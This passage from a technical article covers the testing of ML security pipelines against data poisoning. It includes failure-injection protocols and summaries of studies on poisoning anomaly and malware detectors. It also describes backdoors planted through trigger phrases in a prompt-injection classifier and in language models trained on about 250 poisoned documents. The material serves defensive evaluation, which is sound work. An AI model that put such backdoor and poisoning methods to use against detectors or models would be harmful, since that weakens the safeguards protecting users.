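With a hostile share of 5% and α = 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 when the detector accepts every normal point. In the bell-curve example, the false positive rate passes 0.5% when θ reaches about 0.4, so the safeguard would stop the 40% attacker long before the average drifted uncontrollably. However, the safeguard needs trustworthy normal data to measure the rate. An attacker who only wanted to stop the detector from adapting could also trigger it deliberately, so a tester should try that too.

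These results cover one simple detector and an attacker who knows its exact state. Proving results about attackers who react to other kinds of learner is a separate, harder problem.

### Raising the poison slowly

Earlier experiments on a more complicated detector had shown that an attacker can gain by poisoning it slowly. The detector monitored traffic volumes across Abilene, a US research network with 12 main nodes. It used principal component analysis to find the few directions in which normal traffic varies most, and raised an alarm when too much of the traffic fell outside them. To hide a later denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic, the attacker first sent useless extra traffic along the same route so that the detector would learn to treat large swings there as normal.

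*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) compared poisoning within a single week with a "boiling frog" attack, in which the extra traffic grows from week to week. The detector retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, after discarding any periods it had flagged as abnormal. Nelson's dissertation, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), gives the fullest results.

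Before poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of the denial-of-service attacks. When the attacker's extra traffic grew by 5% a week, the detector missed 50% after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70%. The attacker had to increase traffic on the affected links by about 18% at once to make the detector miss 50% within a single week.

Growth of 5% a week, if it compounds, raises traffic by about 16% after three weeks, so the total amounts are closer than they look. Spreading the poison out mainly helps the attacker hide it, since no single week shows a large jump and the detector has already adjusted to the previous week's increase. Under the slower schedules, the weekly filter discarded only about 5% of the poison. It discarded much more at first under the 15% schedule, but after about a month it was too contaminated to do better than under the slower ones.

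The detector can also improve as the attack proceeds. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) presents a robust version that gives extreme data less influence on the principal components. When Nelson raised the poison by 2% a week, this version still missed fewer than 20% of attacks after ten weeks, while the original missed more than half. Under the 5% and 15% schedules, the robust version's miss rate peaked after a few weeks and then fell, because the poison became large enough for the detector to recognise and discard. A short test would therefore overrate the original detector, and could underrate the robust one if it stopped at the peak.

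The multi-week runs used simulated traffic with no long-term drift. Nelson had six months of real Abilene data, but the traffic changed so much that the original detector often performed poorly from one week to the next even without poisoning. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the attack, but it does not show how quickly it would work on a live network.

Gradual poisoning does not always succeed. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) examined detectors based on autoencoders, which are neural networks that learn to compress and rebuild normal data. The detector raises an alert when the rebuilt version differs too much from the original. In tests on an artificial wave signal, the attacker fed the detector a series of signals that moved step by step from normal towards the intended attack. This worked for small attacks. For larger ones, the researchers found no sequence that avoided an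 alert on either the poison or a clean sample kept for checking. Keeping such a sample takes little effort, and a test should record whether it triggers an alert before the attack succeeds.

On images, by contrast, *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021) reported that poison built up over successive updates got past anomaly detection more easily than ordinary poison did. Whether spreading poison over many updates helps an attacker therefore seems to depend on the detector and its checks, so a tester cannot assume that a result from one system holds for another.

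### Poison in the stored examples

A neural network that trains only on the newest data tends to lose what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is a replay buffer, a store of old examples that the pipeline mixes into every later update. But an attacker who can write to the buffer can influence every update that uses it.

In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) tested this on CICIDS2017, a public collection of labelled network traffic. They trained a detector in four stages, each introducing two of eight traffic classes. Harmless traffic appeared only in the first stage. With clean stores holding between 1% and 10% of each class, the final model labelled more than 99% of the test traffic correctly.

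The researchers then flipped the label of every stored example. They report that this "collapses the model entirely" at a 1% budget, with accuracy falling to 0.0053. The 1% is the size of the store, not the share of its labels that were flipped.

Even a small store of examples can make up much of an update's training data. The published class counts imply that, in the last stage, about 6,800 stored examples were combined with about 3,500 new ones. Poison therefore made up about two-thirds of that update's training data, compared with under 4% in the second stage. A tester who reports a poisoning rate for such a pipeline needs to give it for each update.

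With a completely corrupted store, the model's final accuracy was 0.0053, about the same as the 0.0052 it reached with no store. The two classes from the last stage make up 0.52% of the test traffic, so a model that has forgotten every other class scores about 0.0052.

The two failures differed, however. Macro-F1, the equally weighted average of the F1 scores for all eight classes, was 0.207 with the corrupted store and 0.001 with no store. A model that gave all traffic the same label could score at most one-eighth, or 0.125, so the poisoned model must still have recognised at least two classes. These were probably the newest ones, whose labels were correct.

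The researchers used the timing between packets as the backdoor's trigger. They altered it in some stored examples and labelled those examples harmless. Accuracy fell from 0.9995 to 0.9992 with the 1% store and to 0.9776 with the 10% store. Macro-F1 fell further, from 0.996 to 0.968 and 0.893 respectively, so a team that tracked each class separately would have had a better chance of noticing.

Ariffin and colleagues report an attack success rate of 95% to 100%, but that range covers only six of their nine measurements. The other three were 150%, 199% and 220%, which are impossible for a share of inputs. The researchers estimated the rate by subtracting the clean model's ordinary errors and dividing by the number of newly altered test samples. They attribute the impossible values to this method, which fails when that number is small or when samples altered in an earlier round remain in the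 test set. As described, the method also does not check whether the changed timing alone would fool a clean model. The results support a strong backdoor, particularly with the 10% store, where all three measurements are possible values, but they do not support a precise success rate.

This attacker could write to the store and corrupted it again after every stage, so the experiment does not show how long the effects of a single act of tampering would last. It also used one dataset, one random seed and an unusual schedule in which harmless traffic never returns. When harmless traffic appeared in every stage, the model without a store still reached an accuracy of 0.77, so flipped labels would probably cause a smaller drop in accuracy under that schedule. The researchers did not test either attack under this more realistic schedule.

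### When a second model chooses what analysts see

Some pipelines use a drift detector, a separate model that flags files unlike the training data. Analysts inspect those files, and the pipeline uses them to retrain the classifier. A malicious file escapes detection only if the classifier labels it harmless and the drift detector does not flag it.

In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), a different group from those behind Jigsaw Puzzle and Bi-Iocane, tested attacks on a malware classifier and a drift detector together. Analysts could usually inspect the 500 most unusual files from a month's intake, and the researchers assumed that they would block any malware among them. An attack succeeded only if the classifier labelled the malicious file benign and the drift detector left it out of those 500. The attacker knew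 a tenth of the training data and tried to plant a clean-label backdoor.

In tests of the classifier alone, the largest trigger on Windows files worked mostly by evasion, and poisoning added little or nothing. With 100 poisoned samples, between 87% and 100% of the malware carrying the trigger passed, depending on which model the attacker had used to design the trigger, but between 96% and 100% also passed a classifier that had not been poisoned. A much smaller trigger on Android apps gave more convincing evidence that the model had learned a backdoor, because poisoning raised the success rate from about 72% to about 87%.

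Adding the drift detector changed the pattern, and with several of the detectors the combined success rate fell as the attacker added more poison. These detectors used an autoencoder to reduce each file to a short list of numbers. Yang and colleagues explain that the autoencoder has to keep the poisoned files distinguishable to rebuild them, and has little room to do so near the centre of the harmless class. It therefore learns to place files with the trigger further out, where the drift detector is more likely to select them for inspection.

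Their measurements support this explanation for the smaller autoencoder. In one set of runs on Windows files, increasing the poisoned samples from 100 to 1,000 doubled the average distance of triggered malware from the harmless centre, from 1.15 to 2.33. With a larger autoencoder, the same increase reduced the distance slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59. The effect does not hold for all drift detectors, so a team that changes the size of its model would have to test again.

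A smaller number of poisoned samples can therefore be more dangerous than a larger one. A test that tries only 1,000 poisoned samples could pass a pipeline that 100 would defeat. The experiment covered a single round of retraining, in which all the added samples were poisoned. In a working pipeline, the analysts' findings would feed into the next round and change both models, so the most dangerous number could differ from one update to the next.

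## How is a failure-injection test for poisoning set up?

To catch effects like these, a tester has to follow a pipeline through several updates while deliberately corrupting its data. This is a form of failure injection, in which engineers cause a chosen fault under controlled conditions and observe how the system responds. They developed the method for faults such as crashed servers and broken network links, and parts of it have to change for poisoned data.

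### How engineers break systems on purpose

Netflix began deliberately causing failures in its video service in 2008, a practice known as chaos engineering, according to *Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2024), a review of 96 sources. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a widely used statement of the method, gives four steps. Engineers first choose a measurable output that indicates normal behaviour, which they call the steady state. They predict that this output will stay the same in a control group and an experimental group. They then introduce a fault into the experimental group. Finally, they look for a difference between the groups that would disprove the prediction.

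*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes how Netflix tested a failure of its bookmarks service, which records where a viewer stopped watching. Engineers predicted that people could still watch videos if the service failed. Their platform randomly assigned 1% of users to an experimental group and another 1% to a control group, and gave each group its own small set of servers. It then made every request to the bookmarks service fail for the experimental group and compared how many videos started successfully in each group.

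Several rules limit the harm. Experiments run only on weekdays between nine and five, when engineers are at work and can respond. Experiments running at the same time can together affect at most 5% of the traffic in any region. The platform receives counts of successful and failed video starts every second and ends an experiment early if customers suffer too much. After each experiment, it removes the fault and the extra servers.

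Shortridge (2023), in *From Lemons to Peaches*, argues that security should take the same approach because some attacks will always succeed. Her example prediction is that if someone misconfigures a network port, the organisation will immediately detect the change, block it and raise an alert. An experiment like this tests the staff as well as the software, since somebody has to act on the alert.

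### Why poisoned data needs a different set-up

Unlike a failed server, which produces errors at once and returns to normal soon after a restart, poisoned data produces no error message and has no effect until the model's next update. After the injection stops, the model keeps what it learned from the poisoned data. An automatic stop therefore comes too late to prevent the harm, and the test needs a separate recovery phase.

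*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) analysed 150 incident reports from systems that combine several AI components. Engineers took 12 minutes on average to detect a crash, but 4.2 days to detect a failure in which the system kept running and gave wrong answers. These failures were accidental, so an attacker who tried to stay hidden could presumably go undetected for longer.

The experimental group in a poisoning test has to be a replica pipeline, a copy that receives the same data but is not used to protect anyone. Netflix can randomly assign 1% of its viewers to a broken service while everyone else uses a healthy one. This does not work for a detector because its customers usually share one model, so poison in the training data affects them all.

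A replica also makes small groups easier to study. Basiri and colleagues found that a fault affecting only one rare brand of television hardly showed in the total number of video starts. They were reluctant to include more of those televisions because that would have exposed more customers to the fault. A backdoor is similarly hard to see in overall recall because it affects only a small group of files. But a replica has no customers, so the tester can include enough of the attacker's files to measure the effect accurately.

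### A protocol

The following steps adapt failure injection to poisoned data.

1. Write down the prediction and the pass limit before the test. State the attacker, the amount of poison, the acceptable performance and the acceptable recovery time. Also fix the number of updates and repeats, and the rule for setting the alert threshold.
2. Build the replica with everything that surrounds the model: filters, labelling, drift detectors, alarms and stored model versions. Block every connection through which its verdicts, labels or models could reach customers or outside services.
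3. Set aside a trusted test set with independently checked labels. Keep it out of training, threshold setting and model selection, and include new files for each month of the test.
4. Choose the route, amount, timing and attacker's knowledge. Try several amounts, including small ones.
5. Record every injected sample in a separate ledger and track which filters, training sets and models it reaches.
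6. Feed the data through several retraining cycles in date order, and keep every version of the model.
7. Stop injecting at the planned time, or earlier if performance crosses a limit set in advance. Then ask the usual team to restore the detector with its usual tools.
8. Delete the poisoned samples, the models trained on them and any data derived from either. Check the deletion against the ledger.

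Fixing the settings before seeing the results matters because a tester could otherwise easily choose a threshold or a month that favours the detector. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) is a useful example, although it concerns ordinary drift rather than poisoning. Its protocol fixes the analysts' weekly capacity, the target false-alarm rates and a four-week retraining interval before anyone scores the test set. Half of that test set is malware, so the protocol also calls for a second analysis at more realistic proportions, including about one malicious file for every 55 harmless ones.

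Dolejš and colleagues report that at a poisoning rate of 2.85%, the detector's recall fell from 94.7% to 86.0%, but the alert threshold also rose from 0.60 to 0.79 and the false positive rate dropped from 3.2% to 0.9%. The detector's ability to rank malware above harmless files, measured across all thresholds, barely changed, so much of the lost recall may reflect a stricter threshold rather than a less capable model. If the real pipeline resets its threshold after each update, the replica should too, but the tester should also compare all the models at the same false positive rate.

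The test records have to show whether the poisoned data reached the system. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) injected faults into the messages that language-model agents send each other. Some runs ended before the fault could be injected, so the researchers checked each fault and analysed only the 15,882 that had taken effect. They also put the fault-free runs through the same injection software, set to change nothing, so that the software could not account for any difference between the two sets of runs.

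Poisoned samples may be removed before training by a step that deletes near-duplicates or by a filter. The report should state how many samples the tester injected, how many passed the filters and how many reached each training set. If none reached training, the test has shown that these steps stop this poison, but not how the model would perform if trained on poison that got past them.

The ledger should identify samples by a fingerprint computed from their contents. A visible tag, such as an unusual file name or a shared timestamp, could help a filter catch the samples or teach the model a pattern that no attacker would supply. Dolejš and colleagues zeroed the timestamps and checksums in their data for a similar reason.

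*Date order* prevents the model from learning about malware that did not yet exist. *TESSERACT* (2024), a guide to fair evaluation of malware detectors, requires that training data precede test data and that the malicious and harmless files in each test period come from the same time window.

Which date to use is less obvious. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compares several dates for Android apps. Attackers can easily change the date stored inside an app. The date VirusTotal first received an app matched its publication date on Google Play only slightly better than a random later date did, and no better for malware published in 2023. The researchers also found that sampling apps dated 2014 to 2018 from a 2025 archive gave a different mix of malware families than sampling from the archive as it stood in 2019, because old malware had resurfaced in between.

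The best source for a replica of the training pipeline is the pipeline's own record of when each file and label arrived. If a vendor corrected a label a month late, the replica should first train on the wrong label, as the real pipeline did.

The tester should withhold analyst verdicts on files that the poisoned replica did not flag, unless the real pipeline would have obtained those verdicts in some other way. Suppose the healthy production detector flags a malicious file that the replica missed, and an analyst confirms the detection. If the replica receives that label, it can recover using data it would not have had on its own, and it will look more tolerant of poisoning than it is.

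### Four versions of the same months

To separate the effect of the poison from the effect of drift, the tester can run four copies of the replica, called arms, over the same dates. Comparing a poisoned detector with the same detector six months earlier would mix the two effects.

The first arm receives no injected samples, so any change in its performance comes from drift and the pipeline's normal updates. The second receives extra samples with correct labels, which shows whether the added data alone makes a difference. The third receives random errors, such as the same extra samples with their labels flipped. The fourth receives poison that the tester has crafted to achieve the attacker's aim. The last three arms should receive the same number of injected samples on the same dates.

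Dolejš and colleagues ran a version of the second arm. They added their altered malware with correct labels and reported that performance stayed stable, but did not give the figures. They concluded that the wrong labels, not the unusual files, had caused the damage.

The following example uses invented numbers. A detector receives 50,000 files a month and retrains on the latest 12 months. The tester assumes that an attacker can get 500 variants of one ransomware family, labelled "harmless", into each month's data. The test lasts six monthly updates, after which the training set contains 3,000 poisoned samples, about 0.5% of the total. To pass, the detector must keep recall at 90% or higher and miss no more than 20% of new files from the chosen family, with false positives held at 1%. All four arms start with a recall of 95.0% and miss 6% of the family.

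| Arm (invented results after six updates) | Recall | Chosen family missed |
|---|---|---|
| No injection | 92.1% | 9% |
| 500 random malware files a month, correctly labelled | 92.3% | 9% |
| The same files, labelled harmless | 91.0% | 12% |
| 500 variants of the chosen family, labelled harmless | 91.2% | 64% |

Recall in the poisoned arm fell by 3.8 percentage points, but it fell by 2.9 points without any injection. Without the first arm, the team would blame the attacker for damage caused mostly by drift. Comparing the second and third arms shows that wrong labels on random malware reduced recall by 1.3 points. The crafted poison reduced overall recall no more than the random errors did, but it raised the share of the chosen family that the detector missed from 12% to 64%. The detector therefore fails, although it would have passed a test with only random errors.

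For clean-label poison, the third arm should contain files with random changes about as large as the attacker's. Flipping labels would be the wrong comparison, because the attacker leaves them correct.

### Repeating the test

Training usually involves some chance, for example in the order of the training data. A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, and repeating the test with several seeds shows how much the results vary by chance. The November 2026 triage protocol uses at least five seeds.

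Using the same seeds in every arm makes the comparison more precise. In the invented example, suppose the correctly labelled extra samples changed recall by +0.6, −0.3, +0.5, −0.1 and +0.3 points in the five runs. The average is +0.2, but the sign varies, so the team has no good evidence that the extra samples helped. If the crafted poison hid 58%, 61%, 64%, 66% and 71% of the family, the harm is clear. The team should publish all five figures as well as their average, because the real pipeline may train only one model each month, and customers would get that model's result rather than the average.

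Repeating the test with different seeds does not show whether the chosen months were unusual. Chow and colleagues use the term "temporal luck" for a convenient split between training and test periods that can make a detector look better than it is. Repeating the test from several starting months addresses this problem but requires training more models. Four arms with five seeds and six updates already require 120 trained models, and each extra starting month or amount of poison adds more. A team with a limited budget could try many settings once with a small model and then repeat only the most damaging ones on the full replica.

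### Real files or altered feature values

A tester can inject poison as complete files or as lists of feature values. Injecting feature values is quicker and safer, since nobody has to handle working malware, and it gives the tester precise control over the amount of poison. But the values may describe a program that nobody could build. They also bypass the parts of the pipeline that receive, unpack and label files, so the tester must assume that the attacker can fool whatever assigns the labels.

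The limits placed on the attacker can change the result a great deal. Severi and colleagues' backdoor hid far less malware when the attacker could change only features that were safe to edit in real programs and had to design the trigger using a different type of model from the one under attack.

Dolejš and colleagues made their poisoned samples by altering real Windows programs. Their first method used a different type of model to calculate which bytes to change and fooled the attacker's stand-in for the detector only 0.3% of the time. Adding pieces of harmless programs worked on up to 50.8% of the malware. A test that used only the first method would have produced almost no poison, and the team might have wrongly concluded from this weak attack that its detector was strong.

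It makes sense to test many amounts of poison using feature values, and to use a smaller number of real files to check that the poison can get through the whole pipeline. Real malware has to stay on isolated machines. Testers should not upload their files to shared services such as VirusTotal, because other companies train on that data and may copy it before anyone can delete it. A private set of antivirus engines can supply the labels instead.

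### Letting software look for damaging errors

A tester who designs the poison by hand may miss the most harmful kind. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents SAVAGE, software that automates the search for it. SAVAGE corrupts the training data, runs the pipeline, measures the result and uses that measurement to choose the next corruption to try. It does not require information about how the pipeline works.

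The software searches for rules for corrupting data that people can read. In a dataset about diabetes, for example, it deleted values for women with diabetes who had no family history of it and had been pregnant no more than twice. One part of the search selects the columns the rule depends on. It starts with single columns, keeps the most damaging candidates and extends them by one column at a time. The other part adjusts details such as where a range begins and how many of the matching rows to corrupt. The user limits the total amount of corruption and can exclude unrealistic rules.

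On clean diabetes data, the model had an F1 score of 0.95. Deleting values in up to 10% of the rows lowered it to 0.88 when the deletions followed a rule earlier researchers wrote by hand, and to 0.81 when they followed the rule SAVAGE found. At 30%, the scores were 0.87 and 0.36. Deletions did the most harm when they depended on the correct answer, which the earlier researchers' rules had not allowed.

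Zhu and colleagues also compared SAVAGE, their software, with random deletion and two established poisoning methods, using census data on people's incomes. They measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. With 10% of the rows corrupted, a logistic regression model scored 0.85 after the worst of 100 random attempts, 0.83 and 0.79 after the two established methods, and 0.58 after SAVAGE. Even with half of the rows corrupted, the model scored 0.85 after the worst random attempt. Random errors are therefore a useful comparison but a poor estimate of the worst case.

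The comparison probably favours SAVAGE, because the researchers tested only missing values in tables with meaningful columns, and they note that most poisoning methods were designed for other kinds of data. None of the datasets came from security. In a malware pipeline, SAVAGE might look for wrong labels that affect only files from one supplier, or only programs above a certain size. The search would also have to measure how far the errors advance the attacker's aim, since a rule that lowers overall performance may do little to hide one ransomware family.

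Each attempt requires retraining the model. SAVAGE took less than 20 minutes on 30,000 mortgage records, but the researchers estimated 17.8 hours for the full set of 3.2 million. They found that rules discovered on a 1% sample did similar damage to the full data, so a security team could search on a small sample first. The team should then measure the damage on test files the search never used, because the software picks the rule that happens to do the most harm to the files it measures.

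### Testing the safeguards, the alarms and the people

Paul and Nandy ran controlled experiments that are a good model for testing the system around a detector. They built a system of six components, including a document search, a language model and a program that calls outside tools. They then designed 23 faults, one for each type of failure in their incident reports, and ran each fault 100 times with and without each safeguard. They recorded how many components the fault reached, how long it took to detect, what share of the requests in progress it affected and how long it took to repair.

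One safeguard, giving each component its own allocation of memory and other resources, reduced the share of requests affected from 78% to 28%. Quality checks between components caught 73% of the silent failures. Repairs took 8.4 minutes on average with at least three safeguards and 28.7 minutes with only basic monitoring. The researchers acknowledge that this baseline was weak, because many companies would at least retry failed requests automatically. The repair times are also of little use for estimating how long a silent failure would last in practice, because those in the incident reports went unnoticed for days on average.

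A poisoning test can use the same design by running the crafted-poison arm with and without the filter, then with and without the drift detector, to show which safeguard provides the protection. In Paul and Nandy's experiments, however, nobody changed a fault after seeing which safeguard had stopped it, so running each fault 100 times measures chance variation and not the effect of an opponent who adapts.

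Failure injection is particularly good at exposing weaknesses that do not depend on the exact attack. For example, an alarm may fire but send its message to a mailbox nobody reads, or the team may be unable to trace a bad sample because the pipeline never recorded who supplied it. The tester can check traceability by asking the team to list the poisoned samples and every model trained on them, then comparing that list with the ledger.

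Restoring an old model may also fail. The software that extracts features may have changed since the team saved the model, or the saved version may already contain poison. Even if the restoration works, somebody has to decide whether to accept a detector that wasn't trained on the latest malware, and the test may reveal that nobody has the authority to decide. These problems would hinder the response to almost any poisoning attack, so finding them is useful even if the tester guessed the attacker's method wrongly.

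The O'Reilly book chapter *Security Chaos Experiments* distinguishes a test, which checks for a known outcome, from an experiment, which seeks new information. The protocol is a test because it has a pass limit, but its recovery phase is closer to an experiment because nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong.

The staff's response is informative only if they do not know exactly when to expect the poison. Owotogbe and colleagues found that chaos engineers usually notify everyone affected when an experiment begins. For poisoning, it would be better to tell analysts that drills take place but give the date only to a few managers, who can halt the drill if a real attack begins. The replica's alerts should be limited, since they take analysts' time away from real ones. The tester should also start some drills on a Friday evening. Netflix had good reason to experiment only during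 working hours, but a team that practises only then will not learn how it responds at other times.

### Replica or production

*Principles of Chaos Engineering* strongly favors experiments on the live system, because systems behave differently under real traffic. Owotogbe and colleagues also report that tests on a copy of the system may miss some of the complexity of real operations and should complement live tests. However, *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) warns that faults in a live system can corrupt data, inconvenience users and cost money. It adds that engineers can often observe more on a copy, where they don't have to worry about slowing the service down or about restrictions on access to private data.

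The case for testing on a replica is much stronger for poisoned training data than for a failed server. A live experiment would leave customers without protection from some malware until the team had replaced the model on every machine. Other companies might also copy the detector's wrong verdicts into their own training data. A team would probably not learn enough from a live experiment to justify these risks.

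Some parts of the response need a live test, but not poisoned data. The team can restore an older, clean model on a small share of machines and check that it loads and works, with a current signature scanner running beside it. It can send a harmless, clearly marked file through the live intake and confirm that the pipeline records the file's source and that staff can remove the file before the next update. It can also trigger a poisoning alarm by hand to find out who responds.

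These live drills also need a stop rule, but one that is too sensitive can halt harmless experiments. At Netflix, a single faulty device that kept retrying could produce enough errors to make an experiment look harmful, so Basiri and colleagues had to raise the error limit for automatic stops substantially. A team can avoid some of these false stops by recording how much its measurements vary on ordinary days before it sets the limit.

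## Which measurements reveal the damage?

A completed test produces dozens of models trained on different amounts and kinds of poisoned data. The usual summary is a tolerance curve, which plots detection performance against the amount of poison injected.

### Drawing and reading the curve

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) poisoned a small language model that recognises prompt injections, which are messages that try to make an AI system follow an attacker's instructions. Lelle took a clean training set of 546 messages and added malicious ones that began with a trigger phrase and were labelled "harmless". Lelle then tested the model on 60 other malicious messages, with and without the trigger.

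| Poisoned examples | Triggered attacks missed | Ordinary attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 91.7% |
| 5 | 0% | 96.7% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 95.0% |
| 15 (average of three models) | 31.1% | 91.7% |
| 20 (average of three models) | 72.8% | 95.0% |
| 25 | 100% | 91.7% |
| 50 | 100% | 90.0% |

Each kind of harm needs its own curve. Ordinary recall stays nearly flat as poisoned examples are added, while the success rate of triggered attacks rises from almost nothing to 100%. A team that plotted only recall would conclude that 50 poisoned examples did almost no harm.

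To read a curve, the team marks its limit, such as 5% of triggered attacks missed, and finds the largest number of poisoned examples tested before the results cross it. Here that number is 10. Lelle tested nothing between 10 and 15, so the results don't support a claim about 12.

The curve should show each run separately because results vary between runs. With 22 poisoned examples, Lelle's three models missed an average of 69% of triggered attacks, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. With 21 examples, the average was higher, at 79%. Lelle attributes the spread to some messages being more effective as poison than others. But the seed that selected the messages also set the model's initial weights and the order of its training data, so the experiment cannot separate these causes.

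Damage can also fall as the amount of poison increases, as in the drift-detector experiments described earlier, so passing a test with a large amount does not show that the system would pass with a smaller one.

If poisoning depends on fooling a labelling service, the tester also has to vary the share of poisoned samples that get the wrong label. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) tested this with Windows malware that software had altered to look harmless. On each of two datasets, they trained 99 detectors, one for each combination of nine amounts of altered malware (from 0.1% to 20% of the training data) and eleven proportions of wrong labels.

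On the first dataset, the model trained on clean data missed 26.1% of altered malware. A model trained on data in which 0.5% of files were altered and labelled harmless missed 92.8%, while its F1 on ordinary files stayed at 0.996. When at least a fifth of the added files were mislabelled, the detector missed more altered malware than the clean model did, however many files were added. When a tenth or fewer were mislabelled, it usually missed less, because it learned to recognise the alterations from the correctly labelled files. A filter or labelling service that leaves no more than a tenth of the added files mislabelled can therefore improve detection of altered malware.

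The 0.5% figure is a poor guide to other detectors. The first dataset covered few malware families and had many similar files, and its clean model caught only 27.5% of the malware in the second, more varied dataset. On the second dataset, the clean model already missed 72.9% of altered malware, so poison could add less harm.

### The number of samples and their share

The horizontal axis should show both the number of poisoned samples and their share of the training data, because the share alone doesn't show how much work the attacker has to do. One per cent of 50,000 files is 500, which one person could upload, but one per cent of 50 million is 500,000.

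Whether the share or the number of poisoned samples predicts the harm depends on how the model learns. For the moving-average detector described earlier, the share limits the damage, because normal values keep pulling the average back. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that a language model can be poisoned by a roughly fixed number of samples, even when they are a smaller share of the training data.

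Researchers trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. The poisoned documents were meant to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed at every size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter model. The pattern also held when the researchers trained a finished model further on a specific task, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

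A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it gives the model little evidence against the planted rule. The same should hold for a malware backdoor with a rare trigger. It holds less well for a trigger made of common feature values, and hardly at all for random label flips, because correctly labelled files contradict them directly.

The figure of 250 poisoned documents does not carry over to detectors. Each poisoned document in that study averaged 1,680 tokens (words or parts of words), and a language model learns from predicting each token, whereas a malware detector usually gets one label per file. Lelle's small model needed about 25 poisoned examples for a reliable backdoor. A version with 7 billion parameters needed no more than 15, and five were enough to hide 58% of triggered attacks. In its account of the 250-document study, Anthropic also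 cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for behaviour more complex than producing gibberish.

In *Learning from Limited Heterogeneous Training Data*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a security detector's models of normal web requests on either five minutes or one day of traffic and added attack requests as poison. With 1% poison, the models trained on a day's traffic got worse, mainly in recall, while those trained on five minutes stayed stable. The researchers attribute this to the larger number of poisoned requests in the longer period, which were harder to treat as isolated noise. When they ran the system at an internet company, the model trained on a full day's traffic did worse on two of the test days because its data contained attacks that the company's firewall had missed.

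In that experiment, the amount of clean data and the number of poisoned requests rose together. To separate their effects, a tester can vary them independently:

| Clean training files | 100 poisoned files | 1,000 poisoned files |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 0.1% | about 1% |
| 1,000,000 | about 0.01% | about 0.1% |

If the harm depends on the number of poisoned samples, the results within each column will be similar. If it depends on their share of the data, the two combinations with about 0.1% poison will match. The difference matters to a defender because collecting ten times as much clean data would reduce the harm if it depends on the share, but would barely help if it depends on the number.

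### When the alert threshold moves

Part of the recall lost in the gray-box study by Dolejš and colleagues may reflect the higher alert threshold described earlier rather than a worse model, and the full results show how hard the two are to separate. In this gray-box setting, the attacker knew roughly which features the detector used but not its model or private training data. The researchers altered malware by copying in material from harmless programs, either entries for its import table (the list of outside functions a program uses) or whole sections of content. They then added the altered files to the training data, labeled "harmless".

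| Added to each malicious file | Poisoning rate | Recall | False positive rate | Alert threshold | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 0% | 94.7% | 3.2% | 0.597 | 0.9922 |
| 2 import entries | 2.85% | 86.0% | 0.9% | 0.794 | 0.9918 |
| 2 sections | 5.81% | 93.4% | 2.1% | 0.674 | 0.9927 |
| 2 of each | 5.24% | 93.5% | 2.1% | 0.678 | 0.9927 |
| 5 of each | 6.68% | 93.0% | 1.9% | 0.701 | 0.9924 |
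| 8 of each | 6.73% | 93.1% | 2.0% | 0.700 | 0.9922 |

With 2.85% poison, AUC fell by only 0.0004. This suggests, but does not prove, that the threshold caused much of the lost recall. AUC averages recall over every false positive rate from 0% to 100%, but a security team can tolerate only the lowest rates. If recall fell by four percentage points at every false positive rate below 1% and nowhere else, AUC would fall by 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004, the entire observed change.

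Dolejš and colleagues do not report the poisoned model's recall at a false positive rate of 3.2%. It must be at least 86.0%, since lowering the threshold cannot reduce recall. Customers would miss the extra malware whether the cause was the threshold or the model's ranking of files, but a team can reset a threshold at once, while a model that ranks files badly needs retraining.

The table also shows more poison doing less harm. Dolejš and colleagues suggest that small alterations leave the malware closer to the boundary between the two classes, where a wrong label does the most damage. The alterations may matter less than this implies. Adding two import entries changed how the attacker's stand-in model classified only 2.9% of the malware, yet the model classified 32.6% of the altered files as harmless. It had therefore already misclassified most of those files before they were altered. If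 they made up most of the poison, the damage may have come mainly from mislabelling malware that was already hard to detect. A control arm with the same files, unaltered but mislabelled, could settle the question.

As a defence, the study proposed a filter of three models that had to agree before a file entered the training data. It removed 95.6% of the poison in a test on files with eight additions of each kind. The researchers say that one of the three models can easily detect changes to the import table, but they give no removal rate for the two-entry version that did the most damage. The filter also kept only 84.5% of clean data. At that rate, a vendor receiving 50,000 clean files a month would have to discard or manually check 7,750 of them. These may well include the unfamiliar software that would be most useful for training the detector, since the filter rejects files on which its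 models disagree.

All these results come from a subset of 12,500 files and a single round of poisoning.

### Comparing recall at the same false positive rate

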